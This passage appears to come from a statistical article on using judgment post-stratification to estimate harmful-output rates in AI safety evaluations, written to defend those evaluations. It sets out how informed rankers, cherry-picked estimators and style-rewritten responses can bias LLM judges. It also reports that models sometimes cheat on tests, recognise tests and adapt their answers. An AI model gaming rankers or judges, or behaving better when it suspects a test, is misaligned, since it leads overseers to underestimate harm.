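μ = q₁μ₁ + q₂μ₂ + … + q_Hμ_H.

In a large sample, the JPS mean is close to (μ₁ + … + μ_H)/H, provided that every rank occurs. Subtracting μ gives

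bias = (1/H − q₁)μ₁ + (1/H − q₂)μ₂ + … + (1/H − q_H)μ_H.

The estimate is biased only if some ranks are more common than others and the mean score differs between ranks. If all ranks are equally likely, every bracket is zero, so there is no bias. There is also no bias if every rank has the same mean score, because the brackets always add up to zero.

Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful and the evaluator uses pairs, so H = 2. A ranker who knows the results ranks every harmful measured output at the top of its pair and every harmless one at the bottom. The top rank then holds a share q₂ = 0.1 of the measured outputs, with mean μ₂ = 1, and the bottom rank holds q₁ = 0.9, with mean μ₁ = 0. The bias is (0.5 − 0.1) × 1 + (0.5 − 0.9) × 0 = 0.4, so the estimate is 50% instead of 10%. The bias doesn't depend on n, so taking more measurements doesn't reduce it.

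The next table compares this ranker with others who have no information about harm except what they know about the measured output.

| What the ranker does with the measured output | Share on top | Harm rate on top | Harm rate at the bottom | JPS estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks it at random | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Puts it on top 80% of the time, harmful or not | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
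| Puts it on top if harmful, otherwise ranks it at random | 55% | 18% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Puts it at the bottom if harmless, otherwise ranks it at random | 5% | 100% | 5.3% | 52.6% |
| Puts it on top if harmful and at the bottom if harmless | 10% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Promoting outputs known to be harmful slightly lowers the estimate, because the top stratum then holds 55% of the outputs but gets only half the weight. Demoting outputs known to be harmless raises the estimate by far more, because it leaves a small top stratum made up entirely of harmful outputs, and JPS still gives that stratum half the weight.

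Larger sets let a dishonest ranker shift the estimate even more. Suppose 10 of 100 measured outputs are harmful and each set has five outputs. The ranker could lower the estimate to 2.1% by assigning one harmless output to each of ranks 1 to 4 and all the others to rank 5. Assigning one harmful output to each of ranks 2 to 5, and all the others to rank 1, would raise it to 81%.

### Keeping the ranker blind

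In JPS, ranking often follows measurement, so the careful scores can leak to the ranker. The simplest safeguard is to rank first, as in RSS. The evaluator draws sets of H outputs, has the ranker order each set, and only then picks one output per set at random for careful measurement. The resulting sample has the same statistical properties as a JPS sample ranked after measurement. Wang and colleagues generated their body-fat samples in this order.

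An evaluator who adds ranks to an old evaluation can't do this and has to hide the results instead, along with less obvious clues such as different formatting, a later timestamp or extra logs from rerunning the code. An LLM judge also shouldn't have access to files that contain the careful scores. To check that the results are hidden, the evaluator can ask the ranker to guess which output in each set was measured. A blind ranker will be right about one time in H.

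RSS also needs some secrecy, because a ranker who knows that the expert will measure the top-ranked output of a certain set could rank a mild output first in that set.

### Testing whether all ranks are equally common

The bias formula suggests a simple check. If n_r measured outputs have rank r, the evaluator can calculate

X² = [(n₁ − n/H)² + … + (n_H − n/H)²] / (n/H).

Under blind ranking, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with H − 1 degrees of freedom. Only about 5% of the time does it exceed 3.84 for pairs, 5.99 for sets of three or 9.49 for sets of five. In the nine-output example, the counts of 5, 2 and 2 give 2.0, well below the 5.99 threshold. If the ranker who turned 10% into 50% had ranked 100 outputs and put ten of them on top, X² would be 64.

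An evaluator can decide in advance to drop the ranks whenever X² is too large. If the ranking was blind, this rule causes no bias, because X² treats all ranks alike. But it discards the correction in the samples where it matters most.

The check does not measure the ranker's skill, because the stratum sizes contain no information about whether the ranking is perfect, as Zamanzade and Vock (2016) point out in *Some nonparametric tests of perfect judgment ranking for judgment post stratification*. A blind ranker who guesses, or ranks everything backwards, passes as often as a perfect one.

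Small manipulations can also pass. With 100 outputs ranked in pairs, any split from 41–59 to 59–41 stays below the threshold. A ranker who knows which ten outputs are harmful could put them all in the smaller or the larger stratum of such a split. The estimate could then range from 8.5% to 12.2%. That range is modest compared with the plain average's standard error of three percentage points, but a dishonest ranker would push the estimate in the same direction every time.

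A ranker who knows all the scores could also sort the 100 measured outputs into five equal groups from mildest to worst. The estimate would then equal the plain average, so it would be unbiased. But all ten harmful outputs would be in one group of 20, and the usual formula would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.0, making the reported confidence interval too narrow. The perfectly even split would be a warning sign, because blind ranking produces one only about once in 7,000 samples.

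### Comparison outputs from another model or prompt set

Even with an honest, blind ranker, the estimate can be biased if the comparison outputs come from a different population than the measured ones. This could happen if an evaluator reused outputs from an older model version, or compared responses to ordinary users with responses to deliberately dangerous prompts. Azizi Kouhanestani and colleagues draw the comparison and measured outputs from the same population. Applying the same ranking process to every set doesn't correct for a mismatch.

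Suppose that 10% of a new model's outputs are harmful, the comparison outputs come from an older version with a rate of 30%, and the ranker makes no mistakes. With sets of five, the new model's outputs take the top rank only 10% of the time, instead of the 20% that JPS assumes. JPS therefore gives that stratum twice the weight it should have, and because the stratum contains most of the harmful outputs, the estimate rises to about 16%.

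If the older version had a rate of 10% and the new one has a rate of 30%, the estimate is about 20%. The estimate moves towards the old version's rate whether the model has improved or deteriorated, so a developer would underestimate the change. The bias is zero when the ranker guesses and grows as the ranker gets better.

The equal-ranks test can detect the problem, but not reliably. In the first example, it would detect it in about two in three samples of 100 outputs. An evaluator who has only old comparison outputs could rank many unmeasured outputs from the new model against them to find how common each rank is, then weight the strata by those shares instead of by 1/H.

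### Choosing a ranking after seeing the estimate

The freedom to drop the ranks lets a developer calculate two estimates and report the lower one. In large samples, the plain average and the JPS mean differ by an amount with a standard deviation of σ√(delta/n). The lower of the two is therefore too low on average by about

0.4 × √delta × σ/√n.

If 10% of outputs are harmful, 100 measurements and perfect ranking in sets of five give an average reported figure of about 9.4%.

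A developer can use worthless rankings in the same way if there are enough of them. Suppose the developer ranks the same 100 outputs at random ten times and reports the lowest JPS estimate. The random weights alone give each estimate a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points around the plain average, and the lowest of ten is typically 1.5 standard deviations below it, so the reported figure would average about 9.1%. Each ranking is blind and would pass the equal-ranks test, and each estimate is unbiased on its own. The evaluator therefore has to fix in advance the ranker, its instructions and the rule for dropping the ranks.

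### Estimators that rely on the order

The basic JPS mean treats all ranks alike, so it doesn't matter whether rank 1 is the mildest. Other estimators gain precision by assuming something about the order, which makes them easier to bias.

With the isotonic estimator the risk is small, because a complete reversal only turns it back into the plain average.

Estimators that assume perfect ranking are riskier. Dümbgen and Zamanzade (2013), in *Inference on a Distribution Function from Ranked Set Samples*, compare two of these with the stratified estimator, which is the basic JPS estimator applied to the share of outputs below a given score. Under perfect ranking, the overall share determines the share in every stratum. For example, if outputs are ranked in pairs and a share h of all outputs is harmful, the harmful share is 2h − h² in the top stratum and h² in the bottom one. The *likelihood*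 estimator is the value of h that makes the observed data in the strata most probable. The *moment* estimator is the value of h for which the expected total number of harmful outputs equals the observed number.

Dümbgen and Zamanzade simulated 100,000 ranked set samples from a normal population, each with 210 measurements and sets of three. With 70 measurements per rank, the moment estimator was the same as the stratified one and was unbiased. The likelihood estimator's bias grew as the correlation between impression and score fell from 1 to 0.95 and then to 0.9. With 100, 70 and 40 measurements in the three ranks, only the stratified estimator remained unbiased.

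A little bias can be worth accepting if the ranking is very good. With a correlation of 0.95 in the uneven design, the moment estimator was still more precise than the stratified one at every point of the distribution. Dümbgen and Zamanzade also simulated samples of Swiss municipalities, ranked by their populations five years earlier. About 3% of the ranks were wrong, and the moment estimator's bias never exceeded 0.1 percentage points.

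Gamed rankings could be much worse than that. The next table shows what the estimators converge to in large samples when the true prevalence is 10% and the evaluator uses pairs.

| Ranker | Stratified | Likelihood, equal strata | Moment, equal strata | Moment, 90% of measurements on the top rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Guessing | 10% | 12.8% | 10% | 5.7% |
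| Reversed | 10% | 15.1% | 10% | 1.6% |

The last column is the most worrying for a safety evaluation. An evaluator who measured mostly top-ranked outputs and trusted the order would conclude that a model whose harmful outputs were well disguised was six times safer than it is. The stratified estimator does not have this bias, though its variance would be high with so few measurements in the bottom stratum.

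### Tests for perfect ranking

An evaluator who wants to use an estimator that assumes perfect ranking can first test that assumption. Zamanzade and Vock sort the measured outputs by careful score and check whether the ranks rise too. Under perfect ranking, the expected rank of the i-th lowest of n scores is

1 + i(H − 1)/(n + 1).

Their best test calculates the probability of the observed sequence of ranks under perfect ranking and rejects perfect ranking if that probability is too low. A simpler test counts the pairs of outputs whose ranks are in the wrong order. Vock and Balakrishnan, in *A Jonckheere–Terpstra-type test for perfect ranking in balanced ranked set sampling*, had developed a similar test for RSS.

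The table shows how often the best test detected various faults with sets of five, when it wrongly rejected a perfect ranker 5% of the time.

| Fault in the ranking | 5 measurements | 10 measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of 0.8 with the careful score | 21% | 35% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 36% | 62% |
| Random ranks | 71% | 96% |
| One rank in five reversed | 34% | 54% |
| All ranks reversed | 98% | 100% |
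| Ranks usually one too high or too low | 18% | 32% |

The test easily detects a complete reversal, but with ten measurements it misses a correlation of 0.8 about two times in three. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that an estimator based on perfect ranking is safe. The test's theory also assumes that no two scores are equal, but most harm scores may be zero.

In a large evaluation, the test would reject almost any real ranker, including many that are good enough for the basic estimator. Zamanzade and Vock suggest a more practical use for it, to help decide whether ranking is worth the effort in a similar future study.

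### Why comparisons are easier to sway

A model can influence an LLM judge through style as well as by hiding harm. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether style influences judges more when they compare two responses or when they score each one separately. They used four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The pairwise judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The scoring judges rated each response from 1 to 7.

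For the main test, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of responses from MT-Bench and recorded which one the judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response in three ways, making it more assertive, wordier and more complex, or more flattering, while keeping its factual claims, including any errors. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

Judges switched to preferring the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared responses in pairs, and in 9% when they scored each response separately. The three rewriting styles worked about equally well on average. Larger judges weren't reliably more resistant, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had the highest rate, 42.5%, with assertive rewrites.

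A second test used responses to instructions about format, such as the number of paragraphs, so a program could check whether the responses complied. When two responses followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style, the scoring judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time. The pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their instructions allowed ties.

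This suggests why comparisons are easier to sway. When two responses are equally good on the criterion that matters, a judge that still picks a winner must rely on something else, and style is the most visible difference. A judge that scores each response separately never sees the two side by side, and a coarse scale hides small differences. Assertive wording also misled the pairwise judges when one response was worse, especially if that response broke only one or two of the three instructions, while separate scoring remained accurate.

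Tripathi and colleagues then rewrote the responses of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard to sound more assertive. Those models rose sharply under pairwise judging, but the ranking changed less when judges scored each response separately.

Landesberg found in March 2026 that comparisons recovered information lost in tied scores. That is consistent with this, because nobody had rewritten the responses in that test to mislead the judge, and many of the pairs differed in quality. When scores had tied, the judge's comparisons were right 66% of the time for small differences in quality and 94% for large ones. Comparing two responses makes a judge more sensitive to differences of all kinds, which improves its judgments when the differences are real but makes them worse when someone has planted the differences to mislead it.

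JPS is less vulnerable to gaming than a leaderboard. All the outputs in a set come from the same model, so a style they all share gives none of them an advantage. Style affects the ranks only if it varies between outputs, for example if the model sounds more reassuring when it gives dangerous advice. Even if this misleads the judge, the JPS mean stays unbiased as long as the ranking is blind, whereas a leaderboard built on the same comparisons would have the wrong order.

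When a judge ranks a whole set, the order of two outputs can also depend on what else is in the set. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B to rank three responses, then replaced one. The order of the other two reversed in 7% of cases when the replaced response came last in the prompt and in 13.5% when it came first. If the ranking is blind, this too only adds noise. An evaluator worried about style could have the judge score each output separately, then derive the ranks from the scores and break ties at random.

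### When the careful measurements are wrong

JPS estimates the average of whatever the expert records. If the same appearances fool both the ranker and the expert, the estimate converges to the wrong number, and dropping the ranks doesn't help.

Suppose again that 10% of outputs are harmful, but half of the harmful ones look like harmless outputs. The ranker puts the obviously harmful ones on top and ranks the rest at random. If the expert finds all the harm, sets of five have an efficiency of 1.08. If the expert also misses the disguised harm, the estimate falls to 5%, but the efficiency rises to 1.20 because ranks and scores agree better when the ranker and the expert miss the same outputs. This ranker could therefore pass a test for perfect ranking.

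AISI used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, and the monitor could miss cases. AISI checked it against cheating examples that people had identified, but still reports the results as lower bounds. An evaluator could similarly plant a few outputs known to contain hidden harm and see how many the expert finds. This check would show only how well the expert finds the kinds of harm that the evaluator thought of.

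The ranks can also influence the expert. Someone who knows that an output looked worst of five may examine it more closely, or give it a higher score when in doubt. In the invented population where 70% of outputs score 0, the true mean is 0.68. Suppose the expert adds a point to every rank 5 output and subtracts a point from every rank 1 output. Almost all the rank 1 outputs already score 0 and can't go lower, so the mean rises to about 0.88. The plain average rises by the same amount, because the scores themselves have changed.

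The evaluator therefore has to hide the scores from the ranker and the ranks from the expert. Hiding the ranks is harder if the expert measures mostly suspicious outputs, because a request to measure an output hints that it looks bad. Mixing in randomly chosen outputs, without saying which they are, weakens this hint.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, the AI Security Institute found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

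If the measured outputs and the comparison outputs all come from a test that the model recognised, they show the same good behaviour. Every rank is equally common, and JPS correctly estimates how the model behaves under test. No estimator can recover from those outputs how the model behaves elsewhere.

Sampling from logs of real use avoids much of this problem, because the model produced those outputs before anyone chose them for evaluation. If an evaluator also has outputs from tests, rankings can help detect whether the model behaves differently in the two settings. The evaluator would group each test output with four outputs from real use, with both kinds drawn from the same mix of prompts, rank each group, and count how often the test output takes each rank. If the model behaves the same way in both settings, all five ranks should be equally common.

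This takes no careful measurements. If 1% of test outputs and 10% of real-use outputs were harmful, a perfect ranker would need about 480 sets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A real ranker would need more, and would miss the difference if a quick reading could not reveal the additional harm in real use.
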